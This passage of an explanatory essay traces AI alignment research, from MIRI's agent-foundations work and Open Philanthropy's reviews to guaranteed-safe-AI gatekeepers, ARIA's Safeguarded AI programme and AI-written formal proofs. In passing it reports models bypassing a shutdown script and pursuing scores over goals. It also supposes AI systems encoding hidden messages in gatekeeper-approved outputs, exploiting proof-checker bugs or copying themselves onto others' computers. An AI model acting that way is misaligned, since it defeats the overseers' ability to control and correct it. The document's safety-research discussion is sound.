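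These examples are all successes, so they do not show how often attempts to found a new subject fail. They also suggest that the benefits take a long time to arrive. Nearly half a century passed between Shannon's paper on chess and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares the problem to landing on the Moon, which requires getting a rocket off the ground without an explosion, choosing a landing site, and working out how to steer there. MIRI saw its own research as the steering part. The article also considers a sceptic who asks what exactly would go wrong with the rocket if nobody developed calculus. MIRI answered that people without calculus would be confused about where any rocket would go. Similarly, its researchers studied logical uncertainty because every machine that reasons about the world has to draw conclusions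 it has no time to check, not because they foresaw a particular AI failing without that theory.

The comparison rests on an assumption that the critics disputed. Newton's laws apply to every rocket, whatever its design, but nobody has shown that a theory of ideal agents applies in the same way to a trained network.

### The 2016 review

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made advanced AI one of its main causes. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work hard to judge, so it arranged an unusually thorough review. MIRI picked five of its best recent results, favoring work by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason about computations like its own.

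Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the four papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the whole agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

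The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a proof assistant. They compared the whole output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to world-changing AI within 20 years.

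MIRI had predicted these reactions before the review began. It wrote that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But the prediction does not address the advisers' point about deep learning. And if only insiders can recognise progress, MIRI lacked the outside feedback that Karnofsky had asked for in 2012.

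Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more approaches in a very small field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001. Larger grants followed:

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Period |
|---|---|---|
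| 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the first increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a small chance of being extremely valuable. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists much the same pros and cons as before and reports that a committee's combined judgement set the sum. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020. According to MIRI (2020), that grant was MIRI's largest to date, and Open Philanthropy's money would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budget for two years. The growing sums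 do not mean that Open Philanthropy had come to share MIRI's view of the theory.

### Would the theory fit the machines?

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for its work on how an ideal agent should learn, decide, handle logical uncertainty and judge its successors. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying descriptions of good reasoning, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they cannot describe what it is doing well enough to trust it. But he doubted that this research would provide that description.

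Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. The obvious candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction, and the most he found was two accomplished researchers who called AIXI a useful source of inspiration. One could accurately describe a neural network that predicts its next input as a rough version of Solomonoff's method and still learn nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

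He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. The lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers lowered his estimate of its usefulness to about 20%, and the promise of other approaches lowered it to about 10%. These figures assume that the research reaches maturity. If the chance of that happening in time were, say, one in five, the 10% would become 2%.

Soares replied that Bayesian probability had given machine learning researchers principled reasons for their designs, and that a good theory of logical uncertainty should do the same. He conceded that AIXI had had little influence, but said this was because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He also warned about small early decisions that are hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character rather than store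 its length, and programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes. The example shows that an early choice can do lasting harm, but it is weak support for doing theory first, because storing the length required no new mathematics.

Dewey instead favored training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. He relied on Christiano's argument that such a machine does not need to understand people perfectly. According to Christiano, even a vague understanding is enough to know that people would not approve of being killed, and a machine that is roughly right will ask questions, avoid manipulating anyone and accept correction. One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

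Despite his doubts, Dewey wanted MIRI's research to continue at about its existing size, since hardly anyone else would do it. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a commentary on his essay, includes a similar argument that funders should support research across the range of reasonable assumptions, as an investor spreads money across a portfolio. This is a good reason to support the theory, but not to put it first.

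### Aligning the AI that people knew how to build

In 2016, Christiano argued for starting instead with "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with known machine learning methods, more computing power and a lot of adjustment. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and much higher if advanced AI came soon.

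Waiting would bring little advantage, he argued, because researchers could already study such systems. Suppose that the details of the winning design matter so much that safety research on any other design is useless. If the likeliest design has probability *p*, a researcher who works on it today has a probability *p* of working on the right one. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore speed up the research by a factor of at most

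1 / *p*.

If *p* is 25%, for example, the researcher loses at most a factor of four by starting early. Christiano also guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times more valuable if advanced AI was less than 15 years away, because so few people would have worked on the problem by then.

He did not think prosaic AI would be safe by default. In his example, developers train a system to run a business for profit. The system makes better and cheaper goods, but also learns to extort rivals and influence governments, because it pursues the profit figure rather than what its owners want. He feared companies would know how to build such a system well before they knew how to make it pursue anything better.

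MIRI's researchers answered that aligning a machine of this sort was probably infeasible, and that a much deeper understanding of intelligence was needed first. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since this means ruling out every approach anyone might think of. He thought strong evidence that alignment was infeasible would still be useful, because it would give AI developers a reason to coordinate and hold back. He did not oppose theory itself, and said in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, that he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment.

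### How MIRI changed course

Learned networks, rather than agents built piece by piece from a theory, became the leading form of AI. MIRI had only partly adjusted to this possibility. In 2016 it added a second agenda on machine learning, and in 2017 it moved much of its effort to a new programme, most of which it kept private. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the programme as a new angle on the same confusions, using software and experiments. The aim was to find foundations for AI that people could align and that did not depend on the usual way of training neural networks.

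MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's judgement that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. The researchers had also been moving too slowly for a field that was "working under a deadline". His verdict did not cover agent foundations research, which continued alongside the programme. Because most of the failed work was private, outsiders cannot tell which of his three explanations is right.

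In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in early 2024 that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and most of MIRI's researchers thought that general AI was less than ten years away. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had anticipated. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people until humanity understood such systems far better. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

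Bourgon also thought this plan was unlikely to work, but less unlikely than the others he knew of. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed. She thought that MIRI's advantage over other groups was in research, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies.

### Misconceived, or too late?

The theory may have been misconceived, in which case even a finished account of ideal agents would do little to explain a network with billions of learned parameters. Or people may have needed the theory, but the machines arrived before the few researchers working on it could complete it. MIRI had only three people on its research team in 2015.

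Logical induction is a fair test, because Garrabrant and colleagues worked it out in considerable detail ten years ago. If it were going to serve AI designers as probability theory has, we might expect some sign by now. Yet the leading models do not depend on it, and mostly theorists study it. This favours the first reading, although ten years is short compared with the time between Shannon's chess paper and Deep Blue.

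The success of language models is weaker evidence against doing theory first than it seems. MIRI had listed conversation among the tasks that people could already solve in principle, so it had no reason to think that developers needed new foundations for it. Its concern was how to make a machine pursue a goal in the world instead of a score. Today's agents still sometimes pursue the score, as MIRI's theorists feared, so the problem was real, but that doesn't show that their approach would have solved it.

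The answer may also differ from topic to topic. Researchers who study shutdown and correction still start from the problem that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out in 2015, even when they reject its solutions. Dewey noticed in 2017 that this topic and the learning of human values attracted many more AI researchers than the rest of the agenda. The theories of ideal reasoning and decision-making have had no comparable effect on how people build or test AI.

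Even if the theory was necessary, doing it first may not have been the best strategy. A programme that needs several decades can help only if advanced AI takes at least that long to arrive. Open Philanthropy's advisers pointed out this weakness in 2016, when there was still time to shift effort elsewhere. It was reasonable for one small institute to bet on a late arrival, because hardly anyone else was preparing for it. But the same bet would have been poor advice for the whole field, because it would have left very few people working on the kind of AI that came.

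### Theory and experiment in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 MIRI's agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left to continue its work independently. Scattered groups and individuals now study the subject, among them Wyeth and Hutter, Demski and his co-authors, Meulemans and colleagues, Nayebi, and Thornley.

Some lines of research that MIRI highlighted in 2020 change the starting assumptions. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without fixing in advance where it ends and its surroundings begin. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth, as is normal for any machine smaller than its world.

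The experimental approach has produced much more that people can use. Developers train models on human examples and ratings, roughly as Dewey hoped, and the resulting models follow ordinary requests well. Testing has also exposed many failures early, including models bypassing a shutdown script. Dewey expected researchers to learn from early failures whether they needed deeper theory. So far most developers have responded with more training and tests.

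Researchers disagree about whether this will be enough. Jan Leike worked on reflective oracles with the MIRI group and later co-led OpenAI's team for aligning AI more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He was criticizing OpenAI's priorities, not experimental research, which he continued at Anthropic.

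OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both first published in 2023, list dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards required for models that have them. A company that follows such a policy may learn in time that it should hold a model back. It could still end up like the careful team Soares described in 2017, which knows that its system is misaligned but can't fix it.

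## Can safety be proved for a system that acts in the physical world?

A proof can cover a machine's physical effects only if someone first describes the relevant part of the world in mathematics. The proof applies to that description, so it protects people only as far as the description is accurate. Engineers can describe a water tank or a power grid well enough for this, but nobody has such a description of a human body or of everything a conversation might lead to.

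In 2023 researchers renewed the call for guarantees in a form that allows for this limit. MIRI had wanted to know how an ideal agent should reason and what it should want. The newer proposals require proof that an AI's actions will stay within stated bounds, whatever it is trying to do, so they need no theory of its mind. Steve Omohundro, who had described the basic AI drives, co-wrote both main papers.

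### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool people have for controlling advanced AI. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Its proofs would also be easy to check, because the checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as the AI does not write the checker.

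The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it will follow certain rules. The receiving computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the program. Early uses covered modest properties, such as never treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the method to requirements such as never lying, escaping or inventing a bioweapon.

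This would restrain malicious users only if they had nowhere else to run their programs. The paper therefore calls for a global standard under which powerful chips run only programs that come with a valid proof. Designers would also have to prove that the chips meet their specification, and a chip that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys. In one example, terrorists want to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The AI that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones that would spread the virus would each work only with a proof of safety.

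Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect anyone to prove such things about a large neural network, because its inner workings are too messy. They wanted AI to learn a task, and other tools to convert what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They argued that neural networks are far better than hand-written programs at learning, but not at carrying out what they have learned. Researchers have extracted readable code from small networks that perform simple algorithms, but not from anything like a leading language model.

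The paper's title calls provable safety the only path to controllable general AI. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable attacker may find that sequence. But a computer can be safe without anyone having found the proof, and the shortest proof may be far too long to write down. The theorem also applies to a mathematical description of the computer, while attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it does not rule out every other path.

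### Guaranteed safe AI

A year later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a name and a common structure to a wider family of proposals. The 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They defined a guaranteed safe AI system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

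- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

A typical guarantee has the form

P(the specification is violated | *M*) ≤ *δ* for every model *M* in *W*,

where *W* is the set of world models that the designers consider possible and *δ* is the risk that society has agreed to accept. If *δ* is zero, the verifier has proved that the system never violates the specification in any of those models. Dalrymple and colleagues also count weaker results as guarantees, including an estimate of the risk that is certain to become correct if the computation runs for long enough.

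The set *W* lets designers be cautious about things they cannot predict. When they know the odds, such as the failure rate of a well-tested part, they can use probabilities. When they do not, they can list everything that might happen and require the system to be safe in every case. For example, a driverless car's model could allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to a certain speed.

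The paper ranks the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with all assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
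| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search for failures that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a proved limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For a strong guarantee, the verifier must reach at least level 8, at which we can tell how much remains unchecked after a finite time. But a high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model, which is a trained simulator that nobody understands, would be perfect for the model but might not apply to the real world.

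A level 7 specification is the complete account of human values that friendly AI researchers gave up trying to write. Most of the practical uses that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, such as translating a program into another language without changing what it does, need a much less complete specification. They also see a political advantage, because developers who want a guarantee have to write down their assumptions, which regulators and the public can then challenge.

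### Keeping a tank within its limits

A small example shows how the components fit together. Suppose an AI controls the pump of a water tank whose level must stay between 20 and 80 cm. Each minute, the pump can raise or lower the level by up to 5 cm, while rain and customers' demand can raise or lower it by up to 3 cm. The AI is a neural network trained to save electricity, and nobody knows how it makes its choices.

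The world model is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *d*(*t*), with |*u*(*t*)| ≤ 5 and |*d*(*t*)| ≤ 3,

where *x*(*t*) is the level at minute *t*, *u*(*t*) is the change made by the pump and *d*(*t*) is the disturbance from rain and demand. The specification is

20 ≤ *x*(*t*) ≤ 80 for every *t*.

Before each action, a checker works out where the pump alone would leave the level. It allows the action only if

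23 ≤ *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) ≤ 77.

If the action fails this test, a simple backup controller takes over for that minute and moves the level by at most 5 cm towards 50 cm.

The proof uses an invariant, a property that stays true once it is true. Here the invariant is that the level is between 20 and 80 cm. Suppose this holds now. If the AI's action passes the test, the pump leaves the level between 23 and 77 cm, and a disturbance of at most 3 cm cannot push it outside 20 to 80. If the action fails, the backup controller takes even the worst starting levels, 20 and 80 cm, to 25 and 75 cm, which are also between 23 and 77. Either way the level is within its limits a minute later, and the same argument applies to each following minute, so a level that starts within its limits never leaves them. The proof assumes nothing about the neural network, so the conclusion holds even if the network is incompetent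 or malicious.

Now suppose a storm adds 8 cm a minute. If the level starts at 50 cm and the pump removes 5 cm a minute, the level rises 3 cm a minute and reaches 83 cm after 11 minutes. Every action passed the checker's test and the proof contains no error, but the storm has made one of the proof's assumptions false.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and having a trustworthy backup. After one minute of the storm, the level is 53 cm, although the model predicted at most 48 cm. A monitor that compares the two figures would detect the problem at once and could open an emergency drain, but this would not always be soon enough. If the AI had just brought the level to 77 cm, which the checker allows, the storm would raise it to 85 cm in the first minute, before the monitor had anything to compare.

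The designers could assume a larger disturbance, but they might then have to buy a bigger pump. If the disturbance could be 6 cm every minute, they could not guarantee anything for long with a pump that moves only 5 cm.

The designers could also estimate the chance that the model is wrong. Small risks add up over time, as they did over a million changes to an AI's code. If the chance is at most one in a million each minute, regardless of what happened before, the designers can guarantee only a 59% chance of getting through a year (525,600 minutes) safely. At one in a billion, they can guarantee a 99.95% chance. They have to estimate the per-minute chance from rainfall records and experience with similar tanks, because no proof can supply it.

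### Checking a network or checking its outputs

The tank's checker tests each action without using information about how the network chose it. Designers could instead try to prove in advance that the network never proposes a bad action. They would then not have to check actions while the system runs, but their proof would have to cover everything the network might compute.

The simplest method follows ranges through the network. If an input lies between 0 and 1, the verifier works out the lowest and highest values each unit in the first layer could produce, uses these to find the ranges for the next layer, and continues to the output. If the final range is acceptable, the property holds for every input between 0 and 1. But the ranges are often too wide, and the errors grow from layer to layer. For example, a network that computes *x* − *x* always gives 0, but the method treats the two terms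 as unrelated and reports a range of −1 to 1.

More precise methods keep track of how units are related, or split the problem into cases. A common kind of unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. This gives it two cases, so each extra unit can double the number of combinations. In 2017 a team at Stanford verified networks with 300 such units, designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One property they verified was that a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Verification tools have since been applied to an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only to show that very small changes to a particular picture do not change its label.

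These properties are easy to write as inequalities between numbers, but nobody has a formula for "never gives harmful advice", so a faster verifier alone would not let anyone prove this about a language model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher who declined to co-author the 2024 paper, called the parameters of large models completely intractable to reason about. Omohundro agreed that direct verification was unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. He preferred a gatekeeper, a program that stands between the AI and the world and allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof.

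A gatekeeper needs a model of the network's surroundings rather than of the network itself, and that model may be far simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess, which fit on a page, with a program that plays chess well. However, the world model must be able to evaluate the network's outputs, which it can do for a pump setting but not for an essay.

Even a safe output can carry a hidden message. If the tank's AI can choose among 11 pump settings each minute, its choices over a day could encode about 5,000 bits, or roughly a hundred words, for anyone who reads the log. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, proposed requiring a proof that each solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for some mathematical problems, but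 most practical tasks have many acceptable answers. For those tasks, Ammann suggested that designers could instead limit how much information the choice of answer can carry.

### Estimates or guarantees?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs are about symbols, not the world. NASA's engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or what would happen if a transistor was faulty. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Makers of driverless cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a guarantee that it will not crash. Engineers can only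 estimate how likely a bridge or a drone is to fail, and Dickson saw no reason to expect more for AI.

Ammann replied that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it never excludes anything that can happen. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. The tank's model puts an upper bound of 3 cm on the disturbance without predicting the rain. If that bound holds, everything proved from it is true as well. In this sense, a proved limit of 1% on the risk is also a guarantee.

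This reply shows that models need not be precise, but Dickson is still right that confidence ultimately rests on evidence. Someone has to judge that storms will not exceed the assumed limit, and that judgement is an estimate, though it may be a very good one. Engineers cannot prove that a bridge will stand, but their calculations have made bridges much safer. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

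Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "guarantee". Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring a system for surprises was an excellent idea, but wrote that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The tank example shows that this is too strong: the guarantee depends on a condition, and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds. But the name "guaranteed safe AI" encourages people to forget the condition.

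Dickson also expected any guarantees to cover only short periods, but the tank's proof covers all future time even though its checker looks only one minute ahead. This is possible because each approved action leaves the tank in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe. Ammann describes a general design of this kind, in which designers prove only that the system can always return to safety and leave the rest to a simple, cautious controller. This requires a controller that can keep the system safe, and nobody can design one for an AI that has already copied itself to other people's computers.

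### Bodies, viruses and words

A model also needs data about the state of the world when the system starts, and Dickson argued that nobody can collect this data for the most serious threats. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about a million times as much. The most advanced cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

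In Ammann's view, only exact predictions need complete data. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 1 cm, the checker can test the gauge's reading against a narrower inner band, from 24 to 76 cm, and the proof still works. But the tank is an easy case, because a small error in the reading stays small. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error keeps growing until the only safe prediction is that almost anything might happen. Ammann accepts this limit and says the approach best suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

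The sharpest disagreement was about DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed an AI that could verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replied that a sequence can do harm in many ways, and that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it inside a whole body for years. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

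Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's essay, that he and Tegmark had assumed a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences. The machine would not determine which sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that nobody could make it produce anything not on the list. This is a much more realistic aim, because a computer can compare a sequence with a list without knowing any biology. But the board would have to determine which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new. The 2023 paper had sounded more ambitious, describing an AI that would refuse to produce molecular designs unless they were "provably safe for humans".

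Ammann defended a bolder idea, which was to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious test. However, influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, not to proteins, so the test could miss them. An overapproximation that leaves out a real route to infection is not sound, and a proof based on it would give false confidence. Ammann presented the idea as an illustration and said that it was beyond current capabilities.

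Harm done with words may be even harder to define. Dickson's example was a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. A chatbot's designers cannot know who will repeat its answers, or where. Ammann agreed that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. This is a large concession, since most people use AI through chatbots.

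It also supports Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint, that advocates point to closed, well-understood fields when asked whether the approach is feasible, and to the dangers of powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage that a dangerous AI could do. That is a good reason to build them, but they would protect people from unsafe AI without making a general AI safe.

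A buyer would also have to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Dickson expected this to require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely to agree to. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but these work only if people can trust the hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of possible projects, Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. This is a good test because it is easy to state what a lock should do, but a real lock is a piece of metal with small imperfections. A commenter offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would make such a lock by the end of 2026.

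### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, set out to provide a larger-scale demonstration. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, was its first director.

The original plan had three strands. The first was to develop a mathematical language and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second was to train AI to use those tools, and the third was to apply the results to real "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. ARIA hoped to show that AI could be valuable in business while working behind a gatekeeper, and so build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

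ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding archive shows that the agency intended to give £18 million for the machine-learning strand to a single non-profit organisation. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and according to ARIA (2025) the final deadline was 1 October 2025. ARIA never awarded the money and moved it to the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon produce, without ARIA's help, most of the abilities the programme needed, including AI that writes proofs. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

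In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second round of cyber-physical projects, although existing ones could finish. It had wanted to offer a safer alternative to letting anyone talk to a powerful model directly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview reports that events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might hold back high-risk models. Nora Ammann became the programme's director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. Ammann's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with computer security.

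ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that an attacker who works purely through a network succeeds by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers prove that the program has no such states, the attacker has nothing to find. DARPA's helicopter project had shown that this could work, but proofs were slow and expensive. The need had become more urgent because AI was finding serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The argument does not cover attacks that trick employees, exploit wrongly configured systems or measure a machine's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime.

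The new focus avoids most of Dickson's objections, because a computer program is already a formal object and can be described without simulating a human body. But the programme will now do less to settle whether guarantees can extend to the physical world. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

The call offered three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified components, such as protection for the networks of critical infrastructure. Each eight-week cycle would consist of six weeks of building, one week in which an independent "red team" tries to break the result, and one week of review. This design is sensible because attackers can exploit gaps in a specification that no proof would reveal.

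ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. According to its *Funded projects* page that month, ARIA was still accepting blue team applications, and some of the theory projects had finished while others continued. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October as the next deadline.

The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the chains mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test these applications. In April 2026 two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a method for combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. Larger systems will need methods like this, since a power grid, for example, has far too many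 parts to verify all at once. But by mid-2026 ARIA had not reported a physical system that an AI controls under a guarantee like the tank's.

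## Does AI that writes proofs change the case?

For decades the main practical objection to formal methods was that proofs about software took too much expert labour. AI has removed much of that labour. It has helped far less with deciding what to prove, which was always the harder part of the case for friendly AI.

### Years of work in a few weeks

Specialists took years to verify the seL4 microkernel, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Most engineers concluded that such work was not for them, and Gavran (2026) recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that they saw verification as useful in a few niches at best and a waste of time at worst. He attributes the recent change in attitude mainly to AI. Programmers who let an AI write their code understand that code less well, so they need another reason to trust it, and AI also makes proofs faster to produce.

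Mathematics gives a good measure of how much work AI can save. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, planned to take several years, to put a proof of the theorem into Lean, a proof assistant. Claude finished first, working largely on its own for 11 days and writing 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude's task was easier because mathematicians already knew how to prove the theorem.

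Security firms have started to use the same ability. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Over six months, AI agents built analysis tools and a Lean model of the system, and work on the model produced 95 machine-checked proofs. The tools also exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds.

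Better tools account for part of the progress. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the programming language Rust. A program called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, so the team can prove things about the code as its engineers wrote it. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

### An author that nobody has to trust

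Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check works even if the person who suggested those numbers is dishonest.

A person writes a specification, and an AI proposes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A small checker then checks each step of the proof. If any step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof and the AI tries again. Failed attempts do no harm because nobody runs a program until the checker has accepted its proof.

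Checking an AI's proofs avoids the main weakness of testing, which is that an unsafe system may pass a test by imitating a safe one. If the proof checker is sound, it will reject any purported proof of a false statement, whatever the AI was trying to do.

People still have to trust the checker. An AI that can write millions of lines of proof might stumble on a bug in the checker that lets a false proof through. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people who assess new Lean proofs now consider this possibility, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs. Using several independent checkers also helps, since a false proof would have to get past all of them.

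Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, published in November 2026, is an extreme test of this. It is 17.4 million lines long, and six checkers have accepted it, but nobody yet understands why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he has no understanding of the proof but is "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof I have ever encountered" (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026).

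### No crashes in 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had worked with a company called Theorem to apply this method to 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Libraries are collections of ready-made code that other programs use for jobs such as reading a compressed file.

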